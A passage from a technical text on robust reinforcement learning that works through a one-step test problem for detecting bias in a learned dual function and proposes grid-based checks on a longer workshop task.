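In the S&P 500 task, Lu and colleagues estimated the upward bias from choosing λ separately for each transition. They found it small compared with the amount by which robustness lowers the target, especially for positions that bet on a rise. This supports their use of one next state per pair in that task, but the estimate doesn't include errors in the neural network or in the sampling of candidate states.

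A full test needs a problem with random transitions and a known robust value, but a one-step problem is enough to detect the main failures. In one example, the state s is uniform between 0 and 1. A safe action always leads to a state worth 4. A risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability s, and otherwise to a fail-state worth 0. The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball with ρ = 0.2, and the example leaves out reward and discount.

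The exact worst mean is 3.2 for the safe action and 10(s − 0.2) for the risky one when s is above 0.2. A robust agent should therefore choose the risky action only when s is above 0.52, while an ordinary agent switches at 0.4. If the dual function memorizes every transition, the average for each action shrinks by 20 percent and the agent still switches at 0.4, as it would with a lower discount factor. The switching point shows whether the agent has learned to avoid risk or has only lowered its values.

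The experimenter would draw one next state for each of many random states, fit the dual function and the Q-function, and compare the fitted Q-values with the exact ones. At s = 0.5, for example, the exact value of the risky action is 3, but a dual function that memorizes the samples gives 4 on average. Repeating the test with new datasets would separate systematic bias from random error. Varying the size of the dual network would show at what size it starts to memorize, and supplying the exact dual variables would show how much error comes from the Q-function alone.

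A test could also use longer tasks if the state has only one or two dimensions. One candidate is the made-to-order workshop from the discussion of known dynamics, because the workshop's state is a waiting time. The experimenter could divide the waiting times into a fine grid, compute the exact robust backup at every grid point and repeat until the values converge, then halve the grid spacing to check the remaining numerical error. Repeating the calculation with the learned policy held fixed would give that policy's true robust return, so the test could measure the error in the values and the loss from the policy separately.
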